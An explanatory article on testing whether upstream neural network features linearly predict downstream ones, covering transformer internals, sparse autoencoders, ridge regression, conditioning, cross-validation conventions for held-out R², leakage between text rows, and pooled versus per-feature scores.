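# Testing whether one set of neural network features predicts another with linear regression

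## What the test asks, and the background it needs

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Training sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one, so researchers have to measure the finished network much as they would a natural object. One common measurement is a linear regression. Researchers record some quantities from an early part of the network and some from a later part, fit a linear formula that predicts the later quantities from the earlier ones, and check its predictions on inputs not used in the fitting. The arithmetic is covered in introductory statistics courses, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what the accuracy of the predictions implies about the network.

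### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector, or list of numbers, from the one before it. A forward pass is one run from input to output. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or word fragments, so a ten-token sentence produces ten activations at every layer.

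Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer adds to the activation it receives rather than replacing it, and the running vector at each position is called the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave out some rescaling steps and write the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the output of an attention module, and the output of a feed-forward block. Earlier content therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

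Attention moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over the current and earlier tokens and adds in a weighted mixture of what the stream holds at those positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a non-linear function applied to each entry separately. A simple choice of σ is the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without σ, the block would be a single linear map, and a regression with enough data would recover it exactly.

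### Features: neurons, directions and SAE latents

In this test, a feature is one scalar read from an activation. The simplest kind is a neuron, which is a single entry of the activation vector. Neurons make most sense as features inside a feed-forward block, where the nonlinearity σ acts on each entry separately and so gives the individual axes a meaning. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, so researchers more often use a direction there, which is a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value. For example, one direction might give large values on French text and small values on other text.

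Neurons are awkward units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than an activation has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. To separate these features, researchers train a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. An encoder matrix turns the activation into one score per latent, the pre-activation. A threshold or a top-k rule then sets most of the scores to zero, and a decoder multiplies each remaining latent's direction by its score and adds up the results. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) use dictionaries sixteen times as wide as the activation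 and settle on keeping 32 latents per token. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries, that makes 12,288 latents, nearly all of them at zero on any one token.

### The test

The researcher chooses some upstream features, which the network computes earlier in the forward pass, and some downstream features, which it computes later. Running the network on a body of text and recording both sets at every token gives two tables with one row per token, X for the upstream features and Y for the downstream ones. The researcher then uses least squares, often with a penalty on large coefficients, to find a matrix B and a vector of constants c such that Y ≈ XB + c. The same B and c are applied to new text, and the predictions are scored, usually by held-out R². This is one minus the ratio of the predictions' squared error to the squared error of a constant prediction,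 so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant. Kaneko and colleagues use all the pre-activations at one layer as X and all those at the next as Y. They fit on 100,000 tokens of web text, choose the size of the penalty on a separate 10,000, and compute the score on another 10,000.

### Four claims about X and Y

Suppose the score comes out close to 1. It is easy to slide from there into any of four statements:

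- X linearly predicts Y: on inputs like the ones in the test, a formula of the form XB + c comes close to Y.
- X determines Y: Y is an exact function of X, of whatever shape, so two inputs with the same X always have the same Y.
- Changing X changes Y: if someone overwrites X during the forward pass, Y comes out different. Such an overwriting is an intervention.
- The network computes Y from X by the fitted formula.

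Suppose a toy network takes a temperature in degrees Celsius as input. Its first layer has three neurons, p, q and r. Both p and q hold the temperature, and r holds it rounded to the nearest ten. The next layer computes y = ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p), which is the absolute value of p, or how many degrees the temperature is from freezing. Neither q nor r is connected to y.

Suppose X is the temperature p, and the network computes y = |p|. Then p determines y, and changing p changes y. If the temperatures in the data are spread evenly between −20 and 20, a linear regression can't predict y from p. As p rises, y falls until p reaches zero and then rises symmetrically, so the best straight line is flat and its R² is zero. If the data come from a warm country instead, with temperatures spread evenly between 5 and 35, the line y = p fits perfectly, even on new data from there. The network still computes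 |p|, though, so if we set p to −4 by hand, the fitted formula gives −4 and the network gives 4.

With q as X, the fit on the warm-country data is also perfect. The value of q determines y, because the temperature can be worked out from q, and y from the temperature. But overwriting q does not change y, because the two share a source but q does not feed into y. With r as X, the score on the warm data is about 0.89, which many people would call strong, but r does not determine y. At both 12 and 14 degrees r is 10, while y is 12 at 12 degrees and 14 at 14 degrees.

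The case of q matters most in practice. Transformers carry the same content forward from layer to layer, and properties of text are often correlated, so a real network has many features that track a target without feeding into it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of regressions onto labels, lists as one of the method's main limitations that a correlation doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

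### Why determination is nearly free

If X is large enough, we know without running an experiment that it determines the later features, even though determination, unlike linear prediction, allows no error. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. (A chatbot's answers vary because software draws the next token from the probabilities the network has computed.) A transformer computes everything after a given layer from the residual stream at that layer. The residual stream at all positions of one layer therefore determines every later feature and the output, which can be found by running the remaining layers.

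That statement has to cover all positions, because attention in the next layer brings in content from other tokens. It also has to refer to the residual stream, because the output of a single component, such as a feed-forward block, leaves out whatever the stream held before that component added to it.

A theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, shows that determination is even easier to achieve. They prove that in a decoder-only transformer, which processes text from left to right, different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions form a set of weight settings that random initialisation hits with probability zero, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found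 no two prompts with the same vector. A vector that belongs to only one prompt identifies that prompt, and the prompt fixes everything the network computes on it. This one vector therefore determines every feature at every layer, including earlier ones.

The determining function is useless as an explanation because it amounts to looking up the prompt and running the whole network again. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to invert GPT-2 in practice, similarly notes that recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty lies in computing it. The theorem assumes smooth components, and Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization (rounding numbers to coarse steps) and non-smooth activation functions as ways to produce collisions. Even with these exceptions, showing that one set of features determines the other would not be a finding, because the argument from the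 complete residual stream doesn't require smoothness.

The test is informative only because X is a selected set of features, not the complete state, and the map has to be linear. A sufficiently flexible function with unlimited data could succeed from almost any dense vector, so a high score from such a function would be little evidence of how the network arranges its information. It can be hard to see how selective an experiment's X is. In Kaneko and colleagues' regression for GPT-2 Small, the predictors are 12,288 linear readings of a vector with 768 entries. Unless the encoder matrix is degenerate, one can recover the vector exactly from these readings, so X contains everything in the vector at that position. It leaves out only the other positions, and the rest of the restriction comes from linearity. If the regression had used the 32 surviving latents per token instead, X would have been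 much more selective.

### Origins in linear probes

The linear restriction is older than SAEs. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of image-recognition networks to predict what the image showed. They called these classifiers probes and trained them without altering the network. A linear probe is the special case of the test in which Y is a label that the researcher supplies. Belinkov traces the idea back slightly further, to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Belinkov also notes that language and vision researchers arrived at the idea concurrently.

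Alain and Bengio started from a puzzle similar to the one about determination. By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, so the last layer has no more information about the image's class than the raw pixels have. Yet when they trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Since the information cannot have grown, it must have become easier for a linear map to extract. A regression score also measures how easily a linear map can extract information, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

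Replacing the probe's label with the network's own later features gives the general test. SAEs made this replacement attractive because they supply many candidate features at every layer. Researchers then began fitting linear maps from the latents before a feed-forward block to the latents after it.

### Why researchers run it

Much of the interest in this test comes from the search for circuits. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. If a downstream feature were a short weighted sum of upstream ones, the coefficients might seem to be the edges. Kaneko and colleagues similarly train the latents at each layer to predict those at the next, so that they can follow features from layer to layer. Because this training objective partly overlaps with what the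 regression score measures, they treat interventions, including deleting features, as the main independent evidence.

Regression can also be used to remove content that an earlier layer predicts. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fit a linear map from the residual stream at one layer to the stream several layers later, subtract the prediction, and train the later layer's SAE on the remainder. They are concerned that an SAE trained on the full activation spends part of its dictionary on content that an earlier layer's SAE already covers. On the language model Pythia-1.4B, the dictionaries trained on remainders were less repetitive. At the setting with the widest gap, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its closest match was 0.189, against 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. Poduval and colleagues describe the remainder as what is new at the layer. This slightly overstates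 its novelty, because the remainder includes everything a linear map fails to predict, even old content that the intervening layers have reworked in a non-linear way.

Other researchers use the score to compare networks or layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) analyses regression from one network's activations to another's, along with other measures of similarity. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, applies the test within single layers. X is the input to a feed-forward block and Y is its output, so the held-out R² measures how well a linear map approximates the block. Whipp computes it for all twelve blocks of three small language models to see whether linearity comes with the architecture or depends on training. These scores are easier to interpret than most because the block has no input other than X. X therefore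 fully determines Y, and any score below 1 must result from the restriction to a linear map or from the way the researcher fitted it.

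## Fitting the linear map

The fit uses two tables with n rows each: X, with p columns, and Y, with q columns. The rows are usually tokens. Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent samples. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) avoid this by taking one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. They fit maps between any two layers of GPT-2 and of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. Poduval and colleagues use 500,000 tokens instead.

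A row can also stand for a whole input. In *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026), each row is a video, X holds a network's activations for it, and Y holds the brain activity of people who watched it. The activations at all tokens form a very long vector, which a random projection compresses to 6,004 columns, still six times the number of training videos.

### Least squares

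The first step is to centre the data by subtracting from each column its mean over the training rows. The constants c then drop out of the problem, and the researcher recovers them at the end as c = ȳ − x̄B, where x̄ and ȳ are the rows of column means. Least squares chooses the matrix B that minimises the squared error ‖Y − XB‖², summed over all rows and all targets. At the minimum, the errors are uncorrelated with every column of X, since otherwise a change to some coefficient would reduce them further. In symbols, Xᵀ(Y − XB) = 0, and solving for B gives

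B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

XᵀX divided by n is the covariance matrix of the predictors. Each column of B depends on only one column of Y, so the fit is q separate regressions with the same predictors.

The inverse exists only if no column of X is an exact linear combination of the others. This condition fails with 6,004 columns and only 1,000 training videos. It also fails for the regression by Kaneko and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, however much text they use, because their 12,288 predictors are all linear functions of the same 768 numbers. When the condition fails, infinitely many matrices B fit the training data equally well.

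### Ridge regression and the choice of λ

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution becomes

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. For any λ above zero, the inverse exists and there is exactly one solution. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which measures what a linear readout can still recover after an SAE has compressed an activation, uses ridge for this reason.

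λ controls how much ridge shrinks the least-squares coefficient along each principal direction of X. These directions are uncorrelated combinations of X's columns. If the squared values of the data along one of them sum to s², ridge multiplies the coefficient there by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 99% of its coefficient, and one with s² = 0.01 keeps about 1%. So λ acts as a soft cut-off on variance. Where the predictors barely vary, the data barely constrain the coefficient, and the least-squares estimate is mostly noise. But a network can also carry real information in a direction with little variance, and a large λ removes that too.

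The ridge penalty makes the units of the columns matter. If we multiply a column of X by ten, plain least squares divides its coefficient by ten and the predictions stay the same. Under ridge, the smaller coefficient is penalised less, so the fit relies on that column more. Many researchers therefore standardise the columns, dividing each by its standard deviation. Kaneko and colleagues compute the means and standard deviations on the fitting set and apply them unchanged to the other data. Standardising is also a modelling choice, because it puts features that hardly vary on the same scale as features that vary a lot.

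Values of λ from different papers are also hard to compare. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fits linear substitutes for feed-forward blocks with λ = 0.01, using the formula above on 10,000 tokens. Kaneko and colleagues try values from 10⁻⁶ to 100, but they first divide the squared error by the number of tokens. With their 100,000 tokens, that range corresponds to 0.1 to 10 million in the formula above, so even their smallest penalty is larger than Balogh's.

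Researchers have to choose λ on data not used for fitting, because λ = 0 always gives the smallest error on the fitting data. Choosing it on the test data would inflate the score, so they set aside part of the training data, or rotate which part is set aside. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* divides the training videos into five groups and predicts each group from a model fitted on the other four. Within those four, it uses a second five-way split to pick λ from 16 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁹, separately for each location in the brain. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), which predicts brain activity from SAE latents, repeats the search for λ for each subset of latents. This keeps comparisons between subsets fair, because a penalty that suits 6,700 latents may be wrong for a few hundred.

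### Choices that change the question

The algebra is the same whatever the columns contain, but the choice of columns determines what R² measures, and in a feed-forward block it can force R² to be 1. If X is the block's input h and Y is its output, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, the linear map has to approximate σ. If X is instead the hidden neurons after σ, the output is an exact linear function of X, so R² is 1 in any network, trained or untrained. R² is also 1 for a map from h to the hidden neurons before σ. Balogh uses the input after layer normalisation, which rescales each activation before the block receives it. If X were the residual stream before that step, the linear map would have to approximate the rescaling as well.

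If the encoder loses no information, least squares makes the same predictions from all 12,288 SAE pre-activations as from the 768 raw activation entries. Ridge regression does not, because its penalty applies to different coefficients. When the pre-activations are the targets, predicting them is equivalent to predicting the raw activation and then applying the encoder's linear layer. However, a score over the 12,288 targets weights the directions of that activation differently than a score over the raw entries does.

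The sparsity step makes a larger difference. Kaneko and colleagues use the values from before this step because they consider standard measures unreliable on vectors that are mostly zeros. Their R² therefore measures how predictable the latents' scores are before selection. It doesn't show whether a linear map could predict which latents survive, because the map would also have to reproduce the selection rule.

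Another choice is whether X covers only the target's own position. That position is enough for a feed-forward block, but a map from one layer's residual stream to the next also has to account for what attention brings in from earlier tokens. If X leaves those tokens out, a low score may mean that it lacks the necessary columns, even if the computation is close to linear. Adding the nine previous positions in GPT-2 Small would raise p from 768 to 7,680, and the regression would still give each earlier position fixed coefficients, while attention computes its weights from the text. Leaving out earlier positions can do little harm in practice. Yom Din and colleagues replaced individual parts of the layers with linear maps that use only the current position, and replacing attention reduced the precision of the model's predictions the least. *Future Lens* (2023) deliberately uses different positions,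 fitting a linear map from one token's activation to the final-layer activation at a later token to find out how much the earlier activation holds about later text.

The target Y can be the whole later activation or only the update that a layer adds. If h is the earlier activation and u is the update, the later activation is h + u. The best matrix for predicting h + u from h is the identity plus the best matrix for predicting u, so both fits make the same errors. Their R² values differ because R² measures those errors relative to the variance of the target. For example, if the update has a tenth of the later activation's variance and a linear map explains 30% of the update, the errors equal 70% of the update's variance but only 7% of the later activation's. R² is therefore 0.30 for the update and 0.93 for the whole activation.

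A baseline that copies h forward unchanged shows how much of a high score comes from content that stays in the same coordinates. Yom Din and colleagues' fitted maps scored higher than this baseline in both models. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers, so the carried-over content that the regression found there must have changed coordinates.

### Whipp's set-up

Whipp's choices isolate one non-linear component. The study's three models are GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, each with 12 feed-forward blocks and activations of width 768. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use the nonlinearity GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The blocks in llama-160m use SwiGLU, which passes one projection of the input through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second projection.

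Whipp runs each model with its weights frozen over WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128 tokens. At every token, added code records a block's input as a row of X and its output as a row of Y. Both p and q are 768, and Y contains only the update the block adds to the residual stream. The survey of all 36 blocks uses about 15,000 rows per block, and a closer look at a few blocks uses about 30,000. Whipp uses the last 20% of the rows for scoring.

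The map is the exact least-squares solution with no ridge penalty. It has 590,592 coefficients and constants, an eighth of the 4,722,432 parameters in a GPT-2 block. Each output depends on 769 of them, so 12,000 training rows provide about 16 rows per coefficient. A penalty therefore matters less here than in the regressions with thousands of latents.

"Exact" here means that no other linear map has a smaller squared error on those training rows. A different sample of text can still change the result. Block 10 of GPT-2 (numbered from zero) scores 0.67 in the survey and 0.74 in the larger run, and Whipp attributes the difference to sampling.

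### Trained and exact fits

Many researchers would fit the same map by training a single linear layer with gradient descent, but this can take many steps to match the exact solution. When Whipp tried it on block 1 of GPT-2, the layer reached an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scores 0.95. The layer needed about 50,000 steps to reach that score.

The reason is the shape of the data. Gradient descent learns the coefficient along each principal direction at a speed proportional to the variance in that direction, and the direction with the most variance limits how large a step can be without overshooting. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest is the condition number of the covariance matrix, and for this block's inputs it is about 3 × 10⁷. Suppose the step size is one divided by the largest variance, and all coefficients start at zero. In a direction with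 a thousandth of the largest variance, 3,000 steps cover 95% of the distance to the right coefficient. In a direction with a hundred-thousandth, they cover 3%, and 50,000 steps cover 39%. (This calculation is for plain gradient descent. Whipp refers to "SGD steps" here but to AdamW, which adapts the step for each coefficient, when describing the training of the study's other layers.)

The targets add to the problem because one output of the block has about 100 times the median variance, so its errors contribute far more to the total error than those of a typical output. Its coefficients also tend to be larger, since its standard deviation is about ten times the typical one, and an optimiser that moves every coefficient by similar amounts takes longer to fit them.

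Such data are common in transformers, and Balogh gives condition numbers of 10⁷ to 10⁸ as typical of their activations. A major cause is a handful of extremely large values. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them in a few fixed entries of the activation, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach values around 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B stay below about 40. In models with such extreme values, one or two principal directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance at the affected layers.

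The choice of tokens used as rows also affects the regression's conditioning. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a single entry accounts for 32% of the residual stream's variance in Llama-3.1, but that this outlier is absent at the token where the model commits to an answer. A regression on those tokens alone would be conditioned differently from one on all tokens.

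An unfinished fit is easy to mistake for non-linearity. In a study like Whipp's, 1 − R² is taken as the share of the block's variance that no linear map can reproduce. After 3,000 steps that share appears to be 75%, but the exact fit leaves only 5%. A more flexible model that converges sooner can then seem much better than any linear map. Whipp also trained a layer that adds products of the inputs to the linear term, and its design let it converge in about 3,000 steps. If both layers had been stopped there, the product terms would have seemed to raise R² from 0.25 to about 0.95. Compared with the exact linear fit, they raise it from 0.954 to 0.956.

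With 768 predictors, the exact solution takes little computing time, but rounding error can make it inaccurate. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, and inverting a matrix with a condition number of 3 × 10⁷ can lose all of them. Balogh avoids this by applying a singular value decomposition directly to X, whose condition number is only the square root of that of XᵀX, or about 5,500 for Whipp's block.

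For SAE latents, solving the regression directly may take too much computation. Kaneko and colleagues' regression on GPT-2 Small has about 151 million coefficients, and they solve it iteratively for 256 targets at a time, with a limit of 500 iterations. The ridge penalty helps because it raises the smallest variances and so lowers the condition number. But if a block of targets reached the limit before converging, its score would be too low, for the same reason that the score of Whipp's trained layer was too low.

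## Scoring the map on data it has not seen

Least squares makes the error on the training rows as small as any linear map can make it, so the training error makes the fit look better than it is. Some of the coefficients reflect chance patterns in the sample, and with at least as many predictors as rows, the training error usually falls to zero even if Y is random noise. Researchers therefore use held-out R². They compute it under several conventions, and on a small sample the choice of convention can turn a weak positive score into a strongly negative one.

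### A comparison of two predictors

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define the score as a comparison of two predictors. One is the fitted map. The other ignores X and always predicts the mean of the target over the training rows. Both predict the same new rows, and if MSE stands for the mean squared error there,

R² = 1 − MSE(map) / MSE(constant).

A score of 0.3 means the map's squared error is 70% of the constant's, and a negative score means the constant predicts better than the map.

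The constant is the training mean, which is only an estimate of the true mean. With n independent training rows, the variance of this estimate is Var(Y)/n. The constant's expected squared error on a new row is therefore (n + 1)/n times Var(Y), which is 5% above Var(Y) at n = 20 and almost equal to it at n = 12,000.

R² defined this way depends on the features, the amount of training data, and the fitting method. Fitting the map to more text can raise the score even though the network is the same. The population linear fit, ρ², does not depend on the sample. It is the share of variance that the best linear map would explain given unlimited data from the same distribution.

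### Cross-validation

If text is plentiful, one split into training and test rows is enough, and Whipp scores the 36 feed-forward blocks that way. With fewer rows, the score depends heavily on which rows are in the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the rows into k groups (folds), fits the map on all folds but one, and predicts the remaining fold. After k rounds, every row has a prediction from a map fitted without it. The *Cross-validation* user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, suggests five or ten folds as a general rule. If the researcher standardises the columns, the means and standard deviations need to be recomputed in each round from that round's training rows.

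To choose the ridge penalty λ, the researcher splits each round's training rows again in an inner loop, as in the regression from videos to brain activity described earlier. The researcher then refits the map with the chosen λ on all of that round's training rows and scores it on the test fold. This procedure is called nested cross-validation, and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict brain activity from language-model activations. With the video study's five outer folds, five inner folds and 16 candidate values of λ, choosing λ takes 400 fits, and the refits add five more.

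Every other choice that depends on the score should also be made inside the inner loop. Hadidi and colleagues tune λ there, but they report whichever layer of each language model scores best on the test folds. The highest of 48 noisy scores tends to be too high, though probably by less than if the scores were independent, because neighbouring layers score similarly.

Cross-validation fits k maps and averages their errors on held-out data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least squares this result is a better estimate of the average error of maps fitted to other samples of the same kind than of the error of the one map fitted to all the data. A researcher asking about a network's features wants that average error, but someone who plans to insert a particular matrix into the network should score that matrix on a separate test set.

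### Which mean, and how to combine the folds

Many implementations replace the training mean in the formula with the mean of the test rows. The test mean is the constant with the smallest squared error on those rows, so using it can only lower R². If the test fold has m rows and the two means differ by d, the sum of squares around the training mean exceeds the sum around the test mean by md².

*Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026) re-analyses a figure from a psychology paper that scored a regression with a single yes-or-no predictor. Participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. The predictor was whether they had imagined paying for the ticket. In one sample of 113 people, ten-fold cross-validation gave an average R² of −0.88, which is strange for a model too simple to overfit much.

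One fold was responsible, with a score of −8.08, which alone contributes −0.81 to the average of ten. Its formula, 6.39 + 1.19 × paid, was nearly the same as the first fold's, 6.66 + 1.15 × paid, which scored 0.019. The scores differed because of the test rows. Most of the 11 people in the bad fold had answered 9, so their mean was 8.73, against 6.91 in the training data. Predicting 8.73 for all of them would give almost no error, and even moderate errors by the model were many times larger.

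Simmons's figures are consistent with a fold of nine 9s, one 8 and one 7. The squared deviations in that fold add up to about 4.2 from the test mean and about 40.5 from the training mean. The same predictions would score about 0.06 against the training mean.

With three folds instead of ten, the sample's score rose from −0.88 to 0.027, even though each model had less training data. The test folds were larger, so their means were less likely to be unusual.

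The score also depends on how the folds are combined. The original analysis computed R² in each fold and took the mean, as scikit-learn does by default. The alternative is to add up the squared errors over all folds and compute R² once, so that a fold with little variance can't dominate. Simmons found that pooling the errors this way raised the median R² across the 15 samples in the figure from −0.128 to −0.031, and the lowest from −0.881 to −0.151.

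Hawinkel and colleagues reached the same recommendation by simulating data for which they could approximate the true R². With one predictor and between 20 and 100 rows, the pooled estimate was unbiased. Averaging R² over folds, with the test mean as the constant, gave highly variable scores. These were far too low in small samples and still somewhat low at 100 rows. Using the training mean instead made the averaged scores less variable, but they were too low when the signal was weak.

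In a regression on activations, a fold usually has thousands of tokens, so the two means are close and these choices change little for most targets. SAE latents after the sparsity step are an exception, because a latent that is active on one token in 50,000 may be zero throughout a test fold of 10,000. The test-mean denominator is then zero and R² is undefined. According to scikit-learn's documentation page for `sklearn.metrics.r2_score`, the library by default replaces the undefined value with 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 otherwise. An average over thousands of rare latents can therefore consist largely of these replacement values.

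Some software avoids negative scores by reporting a different quantity. Simmons notes that caret, a popular R package, squares the correlation between predictions and targets within each fold. Correlation is unaffected by errors of scale and offset, and squaring removes the sign, so predictions that have a correlation of −1 with the targets get a perfect score of 1.

### Leave-one-out

When a dataset has very few rows, researchers sometimes make each row its own fold. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2018) show in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* that even the constant predictor scores below zero in this case if the denominator of R² uses the mean of the whole dataset, which includes the row to be predicted.

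To see why, shift the targets so that their overall mean is zero. Without row i, the other n − 1 values add up to −yᵢ, so their mean is −yᵢ/(n − 1). Using that mean to predict yᵢ gives an error of yᵢ + yᵢ/(n − 1), or yᵢ · n/(n − 1). The overall mean would have made an error of yᵢ. Every error is thus larger by the same factor, and the constant predictor scores

1 − (n/(n − 1))²,

whatever the data are. This is about −0.11 at n = 20 and −0.02 at n = 100. Subtracting this value from the raw R² and dividing by one minus it gives the score against the training mean. At n = 20, a map with a raw score of 0 has a corrected score of about 0.10.

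The correction solves the problem for squared error but not for correlation. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) points out that leaving out a high value lowers the mean of the rest, and leaving out a low value raises it. The training mean therefore has a correlation of exactly −1 with the held-out values. If a researcher used the training mean as the prediction and squared this correlation, a predictor that doesn't use X would score 1. The same work finds that the effect persists when the test set has more than one row.

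### Leakage between rows

All of this assumes that the test rows are independent of the training rows, which a random split of tokens does not ensure in text. Tokens a few positions apart share a topic, often some words, and much of the context that attention has mixed into their activations. If one goes into the training set and its neighbour into the test set, the regression is tested on nearly the same data it was fitted to.

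The clearest measurements of the problem come from regressions that use language-model activations to predict brain recordings. Several influential studies had assigned sentences or time points to folds at random. Hadidi and colleagues compared the activations of GPT2-XL with features that contain no information about language. To build these features, they gave each time point its own column, equal to 1 at that point and 0 elsewhere, then blurred the columns within each passage or story so that nearby points had similar rows.

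With shuffled folds, the blurred columns predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. A test sentence shares its columns with its neighbours in the training set, so the regression can predict the response to it by blending the responses to those neighbours. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the columns for the test rows had been zero throughout training, and this baseline's score fell to 0. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above 0. An earlier version of the work, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), reported that on one dataset the baseline's shuffled R² was 103.6 times GPT2-XL's.

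Leakage also changed which layers looked best. On the dataset of short passages, early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled folds, while middle layers scored highest with contiguous folds. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the activations of a sentence's tokens were combined.

Brain signals recorded close together in time are also similar for reasons unrelated to the text, and the baseline used this similarity. A network's activations depend only on its input, so leakage between activations is probably smaller. It can still matter if the regression has enough coefficients to fit details specific to one document, such as a recurring name.

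Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping related rows in the same fold. They can assign whole documents to folds, with any copies of a document in the same fold, or cut a long text into contiguous blocks. Rows on either side of a block boundary can still be related. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for predicting brain activity with regression, reports that contiguous folds scored well below shuffled ones and that trimming the samples at the boundaries lowered the scores further.

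Leakage into the outer test fold inflates the test score, but leakage in the inner loop can instead make the map itself worse. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) groups its outer folds by passage, story or sentence on three brain datasets, but chooses the penalty λ by generalized cross-validation, a formula that approximates leave-one-out cross-validation within the training rows. If those rows resemble one another, the formula may give too small a λ. The map then predicts new passages less well than it could, and the test score correctly reflects this.

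### Pooled and per-feature R²

With many targets, researchers must also choose how to combine the scores. Pooled R² adds up the squared errors over all targets before taking the ratio. It equals the average of the per-feature scores weighted by each target's variance, so a target with a hundred times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. Scikit-learn's scoring function weights all targets equally by default, so it can give a very different score from pooled R² for the same predictions.

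Whipp reports both the pooled score and the median over a block's 768 outputs. The third column below gives the effective rank, the smallest number of directions to which a linear map can be restricted and still reach 90% of the full map's R².

| Block (numbered from zero) | Pooled R² | Median per-feature R² | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
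| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

The score of 0.996 for GPT-2's block 2 comes almost entirely from one output direction with very large variance. Suppose, for example, that one output has 99.5% of the total variance and the map predicts it perfectly, while every other output scores 0.16. The pooled score is then 0.995 + 0.005 × 0.16, or about 0.996. The median score is a better measure of whether a typical output of this block is a linear function of its input, and it suggests that a typical output mostly is not. In Pythia's block 0, the pooled and median scores nearly agree, so most outputs are close to linear.

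The pooled score and the median can even have opposite signs. In two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger model that Whipp tested separately, the pooled scores were between 0.04 and 0.07, but the medians were −0.02 and −0.21.

Neither pooled R² nor the average of per-feature R² is the right summary in general. Pooled R² measures the share of the activation's total variance that the map reproduces, so rescaling a target changes it. The average does not depend on the targets' units, but it gives an output that barely varies the same weight as one that dominates the activation. Standardising the targets weights them equally in pooled R² too, which makes it nearly equal to the average.

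An average also depends on what researchers do with negative scores. Feghhi and colleagues set them to zero before averaging over brain locations, so that a few noisy locations would not dominate. The average then can't fall below zero, and even targets that are pure noise will average above zero, because some of their scores are positive by chance.

### Standard errors and shuffled targets

A held-out score is an estimate, and a difference between 0.40 and 0.45 may be due to the choice of text. Whipp repeats the trained fits with three random seeds and finds spreads in R² of about 0.001 or less. Whipp points out that the activations and the split are the same each time, so these spreads show only that the optimiser is consistent.

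To vary the data, Whipp runs five-fold cross-validation with contiguous folds on all 36 blocks. The standard deviation of the five scores averages 0.024 across blocks, and the largest is 0.062, for block 10 of GPT-2. That block's mean over the folds is 0.434, but it scored 0.67 in the main survey. The difference is almost four times the standard deviation, so changing the sample and split affected this block's score much more than the spread between folds would suggest.

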